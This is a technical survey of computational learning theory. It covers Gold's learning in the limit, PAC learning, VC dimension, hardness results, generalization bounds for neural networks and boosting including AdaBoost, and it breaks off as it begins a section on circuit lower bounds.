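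### Learning in the limit

Gold's learner receives an endless sequence of examples of an unknown rule and makes a guess after each one. It identifies the rule in the limit if, from some point on, its guess is correct and never changes. If the sequence eventually includes every positive and negative example, the learner can often succeed by listing the candidate rules in some order and always guessing the first one that fits the data so far. Every wrong rule listed before the correct one eventually conflicts with an example, so the learner reaches the correct rule after finitely many changes of guess, although it can't tell when it has done so.

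An obvious repair is to require that the learner compute each new guess quickly, in time polynomial in the amount of data so far. Leonard Pitt noted in 1989 that this requirement adds nothing, because a fast learner can imitate a slow one by delaying. Suppose the slow learner needs $2^n$ steps to compute its guess from the first $n$ examples. When $t$ examples have arrived, the fast learner runs the slow method on as many of the early examples as it can process in about $t$ steps, and announces the result. After a million examples its guess depends on the first 19, and after a billion on the first 29. If the slow learner settles on the truth after 100 examples, the fast one does so after about $10^{30}$, so both succeed in the limit.

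*Difficulties in Forcing Fairness of Polynomial Time Inductive Inference* calls such delaying tricks unfair because they don't limit the total computation used in learning. Kosoy and Pathak point out that these tricks can also turn an exponential-time learner whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds $T$ into a polynomial-time learner with the same property. They therefore require regret of at most about $T^{1-\alpha}$ for some fixed $\alpha > 0$, a rate that a learner using only a logarithmic share of its data will usually fail to achieve. A guarantee of fast computation is informative only if the theorem also limits how much data the learner may wait for.

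Researchers still use Gold's model to study what can be learned at all. *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (2025), for example, shows that inputs and outputs alone are not enough to identify every computable function, but that adding approximate information about running times overcomes the problem. Shafer (2021) writes in *Language Identification in the Limit*, however, that Gold's model lost its popularity to Valiant's, and that the limitations of Gold's model help to explain Valiant's choices.

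### What Valiant proved

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, considered rules that a Boolean formula can express, where each input assigns true or false to some of $t$ variables. The learner receives random positive examples, drawn from a fixed but arbitrary and unknown distribution. It can also query an oracle to find out whether an input of its choice is a positive example.

A class of formulas is learnable if some algorithm does the following for every formula in the class and every distribution. With probability at least $1 - 1/h$, it outputs a formula that never accepts an input it should reject and misses at most a fraction $1/h$ of the positive examples. Its running time must be polynomial in $h$, in $t$ and in the size of the formula. Later authors replaced $h$ with two parameters, an error $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$. They also gave the learner negative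 examples and allowed mistakes in both directions. This version is called "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. The definition has to allow some error because a learner may never see very rare inputs, and some chance of failure because the sample may be unrepresentative.

Valiant proved that three classes are learnable. In the descriptions below, a literal is a variable or its negation.

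- *k-CNF formulas.* These are an "and" of clauses, each of which is an "or" of at most $k$ literals. Random positive examples are enough.
- *Monotone DNF formulas.* These are an "or" of terms, each of which is an "and" of variables without negations. The learner needs random examples and also up to $dt$ questions to the oracle, where $d$ is the number of terms.
- *Formulas in which each variable occurs only once.* The learner needs no random examples and finds the formula exactly, but it asks on the order of $t^3$ questions of more powerful oracles. One of these answers whether every minimal way of making the formula true that uses a variable from one set also uses a variable from another.

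Valiant made "no claims about the reasonableness" of those stronger oracles, so only the first two results describe a plausible teacher.

The algorithm for the first class is simple. When $k=1$, the formula is a conjunction such as "$x_1$ and not $x_3$". The learner starts with the conjunction of every literal and deletes any literal that is false in a positive example. With four variables, the positive example 1100 removes "not $x_1$", "not $x_2$", $x_3$ and $x_4$. The learner never deletes a literal of the true formula, so its hypothesis is always at least as strict as that formula. For larger $k$, it does the same with clauses.

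The paper also gave a reason to expect limits on learning. Suppose a cipher stays secure even against an attacker who can choose messages and see them encrypted. Then nobody can learn the encryption function from examples and questions, though anyone with the key can compute it easily. If such ciphers exist, far from all efficiently computable functions can be learned efficiently. Valiant didn't know whether general DNF and CNF formulas can be, and called the question about CNF "tantalizing because of its apparent simplicity".

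### How many examples are enough

Rivest (1987), in *Learning Decision Lists*, reproduces a short argument by Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth that gives a finite-sample bound for any finite class $H$ of hypotheses. Assume that the true rule is in $H$, and let the learner output any hypothesis that agrees with all $m$ examples. Call a hypothesis bad if its error is greater than $\varepsilon$. A bad hypothesis agrees with one random example with probability less than $1-\varepsilon$, and with $m$ independent examples with probability less than $(1-\varepsilon)^m \le e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are at most $|H|$ bad hypotheses, so the probability that any of them survives is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. This is no more than $\delta$ if

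$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

In a conjunction over 20 variables, each variable occurs plain, negated or not at all, so the number of hypotheses $|H|$ is $3^{20}$, about 3.5 billion. For an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the bound is $(21.97 + 3.00)/0.1$, or 250 examples, a tiny part of the more than one million possible inputs. Because the bound depends on the logarithm of $|H|$, doubling the number of variables to 40 raises it only to 470 examples.

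Valiant's theorem gives a much looser bound of about 64,000 examples for learning a conjunction over 20 variables with $h = 20$, mainly because it overestimates the number of possible clauses. The finite-class bound is 500 for the same accuracy and confidence. As with Zhang's 70 million, the size of the first bound had little to do with the strength of the idea.

The bound does not depend on the distribution, but the learner's later inputs have to come from the same distribution as its examples. The bound also does not account for computing time. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, points out that by this bound a polynomial number of examples is enough even for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. The difficulty is finding a circuit that fits them, so much of the later research looked for classes in which a fitting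 hypothesis is easy to find.

### Richer formulas and a better choice of hypothesis

Researchers found early on that the form of the learner's answer greatly affects how hard learning is. By the distributive law, "($a$ and $b$) or ($c$ and $d$)" is equivalent to "($a$ or $c$) and ($a$ or $d$) and ($b$ or $c$) and ($b$ or $d$)". Similarly, every DNF formula with $k$ terms can be rewritten as a $k$-CNF formula, which Valiant's algorithm can learn. But if the learner must answer with a $k$-term DNF formula, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for $k \ge 3$ unless randomised algorithms can quickly solve every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Rivest found it somewhat surprising that enlarging the set of hypotheses can make learning easier.

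Rivest introduced the decision list, a chain of rules such as "if $x_1$ and not $x_3$, answer no; otherwise, if $x_4$, answer yes; otherwise answer no". Lists with at most $k$ literals per condition can express every $k$-CNF formula, every DNF formula whose terms have at most $k$ literals, and every decision tree of depth $k$. To learn one, the algorithm looks for a condition satisfied only by examples with the same label, makes it the next rule, removes those examples and repeats. An early choice can't prevent the algorithm from finishing, because a list that fits all the data also fits whatever remains. The finite-class bound then gives the number of examples needed. Rivest published this three years after Valiant's paper, and in 1989 Ehrenfeucht and Haussler extended the results to decision trees of any depth, with an algorithm that takes somewhat longer.

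### Infinite classes and the VC dimension

The finite-class bound does not apply to an infinite class, such as the rectangles in a plane. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989), give the example of learning what counts as a man of "medium build", defined as weighing between 150 and 185 pounds and standing between 5'4" and 6'0". The learner sees the weights and heights of randomly chosen men, each labelled as medium or not, and outputs the smallest rectangle that contains all the men labelled medium. A direct argument shows that $(4/\varepsilon)\ln(4/\delta)$ examples are enough, which is 176 for an error of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$).

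To treat all such classes together, they used the VC dimension, a measure that Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis had introduced in statistics in 1971. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling the points positive or negative, some rule in the class produces those labels. The VC dimension of a class is the size of the largest set it shatters. Intervals on a line can shatter two points but never three, since no interval contains the outer two without the middle one. Rectangles with sides parallel to the axes have VC dimension 4, and half-spaces in $n$ dimensions have VC dimension $n+1$.

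Blumer and colleagues proved that a class is learnable from a finite sample, whatever the distribution, exactly when its VC dimension $d$ is finite. In that case, any method that fits the examples with a rule from the class succeeds with

$$m = \max\left(\frac{4}{\varepsilon}\log_2\frac{2}{\delta},\; \frac{8d}{\varepsilon}\log_2\frac{13}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

examples. For the rectangles this is 2,248, nearly thirteen times the direct figure, but the formula needs no new argument for each class.

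Conversely, no fixed number of examples is enough to learn a class of infinite dimension. Such a class shatters some set of $2m$ points for every $m$. Suppose inputs come uniformly from those points and fair coin tosses decide their labels. After $m$ examples the learner has seen at most half of the points and can only guess the labels of the rest, so its expected error is at least 1/4.

Also in 1989, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler, Michael Kearns and Valiant proved a lower bound that matched the formula apart from constants and a factor of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. This gap did not affect which classes are learnable, and it took 27 years to close. In 2016 Steve Hanneke removed the factor with a learner that takes a majority vote among hypotheses trained on overlapping parts of the data. In 2023 Kasper Green Larsen showed that bagging, a standard method that votes over random resamples, is also optimal.

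### Evidence that some classes are out of reach

Kearns and Valiant turned Valiant's remark about ciphers into theorems, which Kearns presents in *The Computational Complexity of Machine Learning*. They proved that if problems such as factoring large integers are hard, no efficient algorithm can learn all Boolean formulas, all finite automata or even a simple class of neural networks. Unlike the result on $k$-term DNF formulas, this holds for every form in which the learner might express its answer. Kearns and Valiant also asked whether a weak learner, one slightly better than guessing, is enough to build an accurate one, which is the question behind boosting.

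Hardness results of this kind depend on their assumptions. *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (July 2026) proves that learning small formulas without negations takes more than polynomial time when the learner must answer with a monotone circuit. The proof assumes a randomised form of the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that no algorithm can decide in subexponential time whether some input makes a 3-CNF formula true. On October 26, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the hypothesis, and it has published the proof along with a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs (Popular AI, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, 2026). If the hypothesis is false, its randomised form is false too, and the learning theorem is correct but vacuous. The results of Kearns and Valiant rest on different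 assumptions and are unaffected.

Noise was another difficulty. Kearns and Ming Li showed in 1988 that if an adversary controls 10% of the examples, no learner for any non-trivial class can guarantee an error below about 11%. Random mistakes in the labels are less harmful. In 1993 Kearns proved that a learner can tolerate them if it uses its examples only to estimate averages. The method covers decision lists, whose learnability from noisy data Rivest had listed as an open problem.

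It does not cover parities, rules that depend on whether an odd number of certain variables are true. Without noise, each example gives a linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2, and Gaussian elimination solves the system quickly. A few wrong labels make this method fail, and *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas* (2026) still lists efficient learning of noisy parities as an open question.

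Agnostic learning, which Haussler and others developed in the early 1990s, drops realizability altogether. The learner only has to do nearly as well as the best hypothesis in $H$. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to every hypothesis at once, shows that

$$m \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2|H|}{\delta}$$

examples are enough to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best. For conjunctions over 20 variables this is 5,133 examples instead of 250. The extra data is affordable, but the computing time may not be. Finding the conjunction with the fewest errors is NP-hard, and Kosoy and Pathak note that many agnostic problems are intractable when their realizable versions are easy. One response is to ask for less. Klivans, in *Adam Klivans's Theory Papers*, describes 2024 work that relaxes the notion of an optimal answer in order to avoid worst-case hardness.

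### DNF formulas after four decades

Whether DNF formulas are learnable from random examples is still open. The table shows what is known about several classes over $n$ variables when the examples can come from any distribution. The notation $n^{O(k)}$ means $n$ raised to at most a constant multiple of $k$.

| Class | Time to learn from random examples | Year |
|---|---|---|
| $k$-CNF | $n^{O(k)}$ | 1984 |
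| Decision lists with $k$ literals per condition | $n^{O(k)}$ | 1987 |
| Decision trees with $s$ leaves | $n^{O(\log s)}$ | 1989 |
| Parities without noise | Polynomial | 1992 |
| DNF with polynomially many terms | Roughly $2^{n^{1/3}}$ | 2001 |
| All Boolean formulas | Not polynomial if factoring is hard | 1989 |

For DNF formulas with a fixed number $k$ of terms, Servedio reports that nobody has improved on Valiant's $n^{O(k)}$ running time. Without a fixed limit on the number of terms, DNF formulas probably can't be learned efficiently. *The Quantum Learning Menagerie* (2026) describes a theorem by Amit Daniely and Shai Shalev-Shwartz that an efficient learner for DNF would yield an efficient way to certify that random $k$-CNF formulas can't be satisfied, a task that many theorists believe is infeasible. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) derives hardness from a different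 assumption, about simple generators of pseudorandom bits. Proving hardness without any assumption would be a much larger achievement, since it would also show that P differs from NP.

Efficient algorithms exist for easier versions of the problem, such as when inputs are uniformly distributed and the learner may ask about inputs of its choice. Work on these versions continues, and Servedio's *Papers* lists new results on DNF learning from 2025. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science from the company's October release, and the general problem is not among them.

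### Vacuous bounds for neural networks

The main complaint about PAC learning is that its theorems cover the worst case and are therefore a poor guide to practice. Some neural networks are provably hard to learn if factoring is hard, but engineers train very large ones every day. The sample bounds can also be too loose to be useful. A million 32-bit parameters allow $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ possible networks, so with 50,000 training images the finite-class bound guarantees only that the error rate is at most 444, which is vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 1.

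In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed experimentally that better arithmetic would not solve this. They trained standard networks on 50,000 images from ten categories after replacing the labels with random ones, and the networks learned to reproduce those labels almost perfectly. With the correct labels, the same networks classified most new images correctly. Any bound that depends only on the architecture, the number of examples and the training error has to be the same in both cases. With random labels the error on new images is 90%, so the bound must be at least 90% for the correct labels too.

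The way out is to treat hypotheses unequally. Before seeing the data, give each hypothesis $g$ a weight $w(g)$, with the weights adding up to at most 1. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every hypothesis satisfies

$$\text{error}(g) \le \text{training error}(g) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/w(g)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

The term $\ln(1/w)$ also limited a Bayesian forecaster's total error. If a compressed file of $b$ bits describes the network, we can give the network a weight of $2^{-b}$, and the bound then depends on the length of the file instead of the number of parameters. The file must still be very short for the bound to be useful. With 50,000 images and 95% confidence, the gap between error and training error is at most 0.5 for a file of 36,063 bits and at most 0.1 for a file of 1,438 bits.

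In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used a refinement of this idea that replaces the single network with a probability distribution over networks. For a network with nearly half a million parameters that told the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, they proved an error of at most about 16%, while the measured error was about 3%. In 2025 Marc Finzi and colleagues proved bounds for large language models trained on the amount of text that makes the best use of their computing budget. As these models grow, the ratio of parameters to words stays constant, but their losses vary less and compression damages them less, so the bound on the gap between training loss and expected loss shrinks.

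These results show that the theory can be informative about large networks, but they are of little use for certifying one. By Hoeffding's inequality alone, a test on 10,000 fresh images gives the error to within 1.4 percentage points with 95% confidence, which is far tighter than Dziugaite and Roy's bound. The newer bounds are mainly useful for explaining why training works, though they usually apply to a compressed or randomised version of the network, and only to inputs like those in the training data.

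### Data that depend on the past

Valiant's model assumes that examples are independent, which is false for weather, epidemics and most other processes that unfold over time. If an adversary can choose the inputs, even thresholds on a line ("positive if above $c$") become unlearnable. *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) studies an intermediate case. In each of $T$ rounds, the learner sees an input, predicts its label and then sees the true label. A fixed rule from a class of VC dimension $d$ determines the labels. The inputs may depend on one another in any way, but the learner can draw sample sequences from a simulator of the process that generates the inputs.

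With $N$ simulated sequences, they prove that expected regret is at most a constant times

$$d\log T + \frac{dT}{N} + dK + \frac{KT}{\log(1+N/T)},$$

where $K$ is the relative entropy between the real process and the simulator. If the simulator is exact, then $K=0$, and with $N=T$ the regret grows only logarithmically, as it does for independent data. Simply fitting a rule to past examples can fail badly here, so the learner really does need the simulator.

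Voitovych and colleagues also construct a single simulator that gives positive weight to every process a computer can sample within a given polynomial time limit, so $K$ is finite whichever of these processes generates the data. One algorithm can therefore learn any class of finite VC dimension under all of them, without being told which one is generating the data. They call this a significant broadening of the PAC model. The scope is significantly broader, but the result is closer to a guarantee in the limit. With $N=T^2$, the last term of the bound is about $KT/\log T$, so the average loss per round is only guaranteed to fall like $1/\log T$. This falls short of the $T^{1-\alpha}$ standard that Kosoy and Pathak use to exclude Pitt's trick, and Voitovych and colleagues prove that the trade-off between samples and accuracy is essentially unavoidable.

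Their learner also needs realizability, meaning that some rule in the class is exactly right. Without it, learning from such a simulator can be impossible even when the VC dimension is 1. With a more powerful simulator, which can continue any given history, the learner doesn't need realizability and achieves regret of about $\sqrt{dT(1+K)}$. This kind of simulator is available for some physical systems, such as those with linear dynamics and random noise. But the universal simulator can't efficiently continue a given history if one-way functions exist, the same kind of cryptographic assumption that led Valiant to expect limits on learning in 1984.

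## Boosting and a weak guarantee that proved equal to a strong one

An ordinary PAC learner, also called a strong learner, has to make its error as small as the user asks, while a weak learner only has to do slightly better than guessing. Kearns and Valiant defined a weak learner in 1988 as an efficient algorithm that, with high probability, outputs a hypothesis with an error of at most $1/2 - g$. The margin over guessing, $g$, may shrink as the problem grows, but no faster than one over a polynomial. The learner has to achieve this for every rule in the class and on every distribution of inputs.

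In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, Kearns and Valiant used the definition mainly for negative results, since proving that nobody can beat guessing is a stronger result than proving that nobody can reach 99% accuracy. The definition also raised the question of whether every class with a weak learner has a strong one.

Weak learners can be very simple. The formula "($a$ and $b$) or ($c$ and $d$)" can be written in 2-CNF with four clauses, such as "$a$ or $c$". Every positive example satisfies all four clauses, and every negative example violates at least one, so some clause rejects at least a quarter of the negative examples. Suppose a learner finds the clause that accepts all positive examples and rejects the most negative ones, then outputs either that clause or the constant answer "no", whichever makes fewer errors. Apart from sampling error,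 it is wrong at most 3/7 of the time (about 43%) on any distribution.

### Why rerunning the learner is not enough

Running a weak learner many times and taking a majority vote may not improve it, because the learner can make its mistakes on the same inputs in every run. Repetition works for the Miller–Rabin primality test because each run has a fresh chance of catching any given composite number.

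Kearns (1988), in *Thoughts on Hypothesis Boosting*, a project for a machine learning class, gave an example with five variables in which the true rule is $x_1$. The positive examples are 10111 with probability 0.51, 11011 and 11101 with probability 0.24 each, and 11110 with probability 0.01. The weak learner is Valiant's elimination algorithm for conjunctions, except that it stops once its hypothesis accepts noticeably more than half of the positive examples. At least 99% of runs never delete $x_5$, so their hypotheses reject 11110. A vote among the hypotheses from many runs therefore rejects it too, and the error on positive examples stays at 1% or more.

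That was all Kearns needed, but the vote does much worse. In 51% of runs, the first positive example is 10111. In those runs, the learner deletes $x_2$, finds that "$x_1$ and $x_3$ and $x_4$ and $x_5$" accepts 51% of the positive examples, and stops. With enough runs, the vote reproduces this hypothesis and rejects the other 49% of the positive examples.

The note also contained encouraging results. Kearns showed that with unlimited computing time, a polynomial number of examples is enough for strong learning whenever it is enough for weak learning, so any gap between the two had to be computational. Kearns also proved that boosting works for learners that err in only one direction. The clause learner above, for instance, can always find a clause that accepts every positive example. Each time it runs again on only the negative examples that all its earlier clauses accepted, the new clause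 rejects at least a quarter of them. After 17 runs, the clauses together accept less than 1% of the negative examples.

For learners that err in both directions, Kearns proposed three algorithms that train each new hypothesis on the failures of earlier ones, but did not know whether any of them worked. No one yet knew whether a small advantage could be turned into even a slightly larger one.

### Schapire's three hypotheses

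Robert Schapire answered the question within about a year. Schapire (1990), in *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, proved that a class has a weak learner if and only if it has a strong one. The core of the proof is a way to combine three hypotheses:

1. Run the weak learner on the original distribution to get $h_1$.
2. Build a new distribution that puts half its weight on inputs that $h_1$ gets wrong and half on inputs that it gets right. To draw an example, toss a coin to decide which kind to use, then wait for one to arrive. Run the weak learner on these examples to get $h_2$.
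3. Keep only the inputs on which $h_1$ and $h_2$ disagree, and run the weak learner on those to get $h_3$.
4. Classify new inputs by a majority vote of the three.

Step 2 uses an even split because a learner that saw only the mistakes of $h_1$ could get them all right by outputting the opposite of $h_1$, which would add nothing. On the balanced distribution, both $h_1$ and its opposite have an error of exactly 1/2, so the learner has to find a different hypothesis.

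Suppose each hypothesis has error $a$ on the distribution used to train it. Let $u$ be the share of $h_1$'s mistakes that $h_2$ also gets wrong, and $v$ the share of $h_1$'s correct answers that $h_2$ gets wrong. The error of $h_2$ on the balanced distribution is $(u+v)/2$, so $u+v=2a$. The vote fails if $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both wrong, which has probability $au$, or if they disagree and $h_3$ is wrong. Its error is therefore

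$$au + a\bigl[a(1-u) + (1-a)v\bigr] = a^2 + a(1-a)(u+v) = 3a^2 - 2a^3.$$

This is exactly the error of a vote among three hypotheses whose mistakes are independent. Reweighting thus achieves what rerunning the learner could not.

The whole procedure now has an error of at most $3a^2-2a^3$ on every distribution, so it can take the place of the weak learner in the same construction. Starting from an error of 0.3, the bounds are:

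| Levels of recursion | Error at most | Runs of the weak learner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.216 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.120 | 9 |
| 3 | 0.040 | 27 |
| 4 | 0.005 | 81 |

Progress is slower when the learner barely beats guessing, but even then each level increases the advantage by nearly half. Once the error is small, each level roughly squares it. If $h_1$ is already very accurate, its mistakes are rare, so step 2 takes a long time. Schapire's algorithm therefore estimates the errors along the way and stops early if a hypothesis is good enough.

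The theorem had unexpected consequences. If no efficient algorithm can learn a class to 99.9% accuracy, then none can do even slightly better than guessing on every distribution. Schapire also proved that, for an allowed error of $\varepsilon$, a learner's memory needs to grow only with a power of the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$, although the number of examples generally has to grow at least in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$. This answered an open question about learners that cannot store all their data.

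### AdaBoost

If the weak learner has an error of 0.4, Schapire's recursion takes seven levels, and up to 2,187 runs of the learner, to bring the bound below 0.001. Yoav Freund soon found a more efficient method, but the user had to know $g$ in advance. Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting*, removed this requirement with AdaBoost, short for "adaptive boosting".

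AdaBoost starts with equal weights on all the training examples. In round $t$ it runs the weak learner on the weighted examples and measures the weighted error $\varepsilon_t$ of the resulting hypothesis $h_t$. It then multiplies the weight of each example that $h_t$ got right by

$$\beta_t = \frac{\varepsilon_t}{1-\varepsilon_t}$$

and rescales the weights to add up to 1. If $h_t$ is wrong on 30% of the weight, then $\beta_t = 3/7$ and the correct 70% shrinks to 30%. The examples that $h_t$ got right and wrong now weigh the same, as in Schapire's step 2. After $T$ rounds, the hypotheses take a vote in which $h_t$ counts for $\ln(1/\beta_t)$, so more accurate hypotheses have more influence.

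The proof of the error bound keeps track of the total weight, ignoring the rescaling. Each round multiplies the total by $(1-\varepsilon_t)\beta_t + \varepsilon_t = 2\varepsilon_t$. If the final vote gets an example wrong, the hypotheses that were right about it hold at most half of the voting power, so the example keeps at least a fraction $\prod_t\sqrt{\beta_t}$ of its initial weight. The examples that the vote gets wrong can't weigh more than the total, which gives

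$$\text{training error} \le \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{2\varepsilon_t}{\sqrt{\beta_t}} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} 2\sqrt{\varepsilon_t(1-\varepsilon_t)} \le e^{-2g^2T}$$

if every $\varepsilon_t$ is at most $1/2-g$. With $g = 0.1$, 346 rounds bring the training error below 1 in 1,000. On a training set of 1,000 examples, that means no mistakes at all. The number of rounds grows with $1/g^2$, so a learner that is right only 51% of the time needs 34,539.

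Freund and Schapire point out that the bound depends only on the weak learner's performance on the distributions that AdaBoost actually generates. AdaBoost measures $\varepsilon_t$ in each round, so the user can see whether the assumption holds. This is a great advantage over the merging theorem, because no finite record can confirm that theorem's assumption of absolute continuity.

Low training error does not guarantee accuracy on new inputs. Freund and Schapire bounded the VC dimension of the final vote by $2(d+1)(T+1)\log_2(e(T+1))$, where $d$ is the VC dimension of the weak hypotheses and $T$ is the number of rounds. For $d=2$ and $T=346$ this is about 20,600, so the error bound is vacuous for a training set of a few thousand examples. The bound also gets worse with every round, which suggests that long runs should overfit.

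In practice, boosting often did not overfit. Schapire (1999), in *A Brief Introduction to Boosting*, describes experiments in which the error on new data kept falling long after the training error had reached zero. Schapire and colleagues explained this with a bound that depends on how lopsided the votes on the training examples are, and not on the number of rounds. AdaBoost tends to widen the margin of close votes even after every training example is classified correctly. This theory came after the experiments, and Schapire reports that attempts to use it to design better algorithms did not always succeed.

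AdaBoost can also need slightly more data than necessary. In *Optimal Weak to Strong Learning* (2022), Larsen and Ritzert found a booster that needs the least possible data up to a constant factor, and proved a matching lower bound. Høgsgaard and colleagues then proved in *AdaBoost is not an Optimal Weak to Strong Learner* (2023) that AdaBoost can need more data by at least a logarithmic factor. Larsen and Ritzert's method is slow because the number of calls it makes to the weak learner grows roughly like $m^{0.8}$ for $m$ examples, compared with $\ln m$ for AdaBoost. *The Many Faces of Optimal Weak-to-Strong Learning* (2024) gives a much simpler method, which splits the data into five parts, runs AdaBoost on each, and takes a majority vote.

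### Why every distribution matters

Schapire's proof and AdaBoost both work by giving the weak learner distributions built from its earlier mistakes. This is possible because the weak learner's guarantee covers every distribution. Valiant had included that condition for a different reason, which was that the distribution is usually unknown in advance.

Without the condition, boosting can be impossible. Kearns's 1988 note describes a learner that has to recognise quadratic residues, the remainders that square numbers leave on division by a given number. Cryptographers believe this is hard when the given number is a product of two large unknown primes. Kearns added two special inputs, one always positive and one always negative, and considered only distributions in which they make up 1% of the positive and 1% of the negative examples. A learner that knows these two inputs and guesses at random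 on all others is right 50.5% of the time. If the cryptographers are right, no efficient learner can reach even 51%.

Schapire's construction fails here at step 3. Both $h_1$ and $h_2$ classify the giveaways correctly, so the inputs on which they disagree include no giveaways. The learner then receives only residues and non-residues, and a guarantee for the original distribution doesn't apply.

A more natural example is the class of monotone functions, in which changing an input bit from 0 to 1 never changes the output from yes to no. Kearns shows in *The Computational Complexity of Machine Learning* that if inputs are uniformly distributed, a learner can always do slightly better than guessing by using a single well-chosen variable. But it can't always make its error arbitrarily small. With 100 variables, a monotone function can output no for every input with fewer than 50 ones, yes for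 every input with more than 50, and anything for those with exactly 50. About $10^{29}$ inputs, 8% of the total, have exactly 50 ones. Since no learner can see more than a tiny fraction of them, it can only guess on the rest, which leaves an error of about 4%.

A weak learner only has to do slightly better than guessing, but it has to do so on every distribution of examples, and boosting uses that breadth to gain accuracy. Because weak and strong learnability are equivalent, a weak learner for a hard class is no easier to find than a strong one. For example, if factoring is hard, Kearns and Valiant's hardness result rules out even a slight advantage over guessing for general Boolean formulas, so boosting can't help with them.

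### More than two answers, and wrong labels

When there are more than two possible answers, a weak learner must do more than beat random guessing for boosting to work. Schapire's 1990 paper shows this with three answers, where random guessing is right a third of the time. Suppose it is easy to tell whether the answer is 2 but hard to tell 0 from 1. A learner that recognises the 2s and otherwise guesses between 0 and 1 is right at least half the time on every distribution, but nobody can boost it further. Schapire's construction still works if the learner is right slightly more than half the time, however many answers there are.

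Wrong labels are a more serious problem. Schapire suspected in 1990 that reducing error and overcoming noise were closely related, and asked whether the construction could handle noisy data. AdaBoost often handles such data badly because it keeps adding weight to the examples it gets wrong, and many of those may be mislabelled. In one experiment on handwritten digits, the examples with the most weight were often mislabelled or ambiguous.

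Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, proved that the problem goes beyond AdaBoost's way of weighting examples. Many boosters in effect choose voting weights that minimise a convex loss, which for AdaBoost is the average of $e^{-yF(x)}$, where $y$ is the label ($+1$ or $-1$) and $F(x)$ is the weighted vote. For any such booster and any rate of random label noise, they construct a set of four examples that is easy to learn without the noise, but with it the booster gets two of the four wrong.

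For AdaBoost with 10% of labels flipped, the four examples can be the points (1, 0), (0.01, 0.05) and two copies of (0.01, −0.01), all positive. The weak hypotheses are the two coordinates, so the vote is $\alpha_1x_1 + \alpha_2x_2$. The first coordinate alone classifies all four correctly. But a large $\alpha_1$ greatly increases the loss when the label of (1, 0) is flipped, while a large $\alpha_2$ reduces the loss on (0.01, 0.05). The loss is lowest at about $\alpha_1 = 1.1$ and $\alpha_2 = 10.4$, where both copies of (0.01, −0.01) score −0.09 and are misclassified. Stopping early or limiting the size of the weights does not solve the problem in general.

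Some boosters do tolerate random label noise. Instead of taking a weighted vote, they arrange the weak hypotheses in a branching program, where the output of one hypothesis determines which is used next. But no booster that treats the weak learner as a black box can guarantee an accuracy above $1-\eta$ when a fraction $\eta$ of the labels is wrong. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023) argue in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters* that the boosters in Long and Servedio's example fail because a weighted vote can express only linear rules, not because of convex losses or the algorithms that minimise them. The success of branching programs is consistent with this explanation.

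## Circuit lower bounds and early progress that met a barrier

Schapire needed about a year to prove that a weak learner is as good as a strong one. Research on circuit lower bounds moved almost as fast at first, then slowed for a generation. Between 1981 and 1987, a small group of researchers proved that several restricted kinds of circuit can't solve certain simple problems efficiently. Many hoped to relax the restrictions one at a time until the proofs covered all circuits, which could show that P differs from NP. In 1994 Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich proved that, if a standard cryptographic assumption holds, the methods behind most of these results can't be extended to all circuits.

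### What a circuit lower bound would prove

P is the class of problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time. Clique is a well-known problem in NP that is probably not in P. Lance Fortnow describes it as finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity, 2026). Checking a proposed group is easy, but nobody knows a significantly faster way to find one than trying every group. A fast algorithm for cliques of any size would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP.

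A Boolean circuit computes its answer from $n$ input bits using gates such as AND, OR and NOT, and its size is the number of gates. Any polynomial-time algorithm yields a polynomial-size circuit for each input length. So a proof that the clique problem needs circuits larger than any polynomial would prove that P differs from NP.

Circuits were attractive partly because an older approach, diagonalization, had failed. Diagonalization constructs a problem that every efficient algorithm gets wrong on at least one input. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay studied algorithms that can consult an oracle, a device that answers certain questions in a single step. They found that some oracles make P equal to NP and others make them different. A proof that works unchanged with any oracle, as simple diagonalization does, therefore can't settle whether P equals NP. Gasarch (2026), in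 *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, uses this result to illustrate a formal barrier, rather than the more common informal remark that a paper's methods don't extend. Circuits seemed to offer a way past this barrier because a proof could examine the gates themselves.

Claude Shannon showed in 1949 that almost all functions need enormous circuits, because there are far more functions than small circuits. With 20 input bits there are $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ Boolean functions but fewer than $2^{1{,}020{,}000}$ circuits with 30,000 two-input gates, so nearly every function needs more than 30,000 gates. But this counting argument doesn't give an example of a hard function, and complexity theorists want a lower bound for an explicit function, preferably one in NP.

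### Parity and random restrictions

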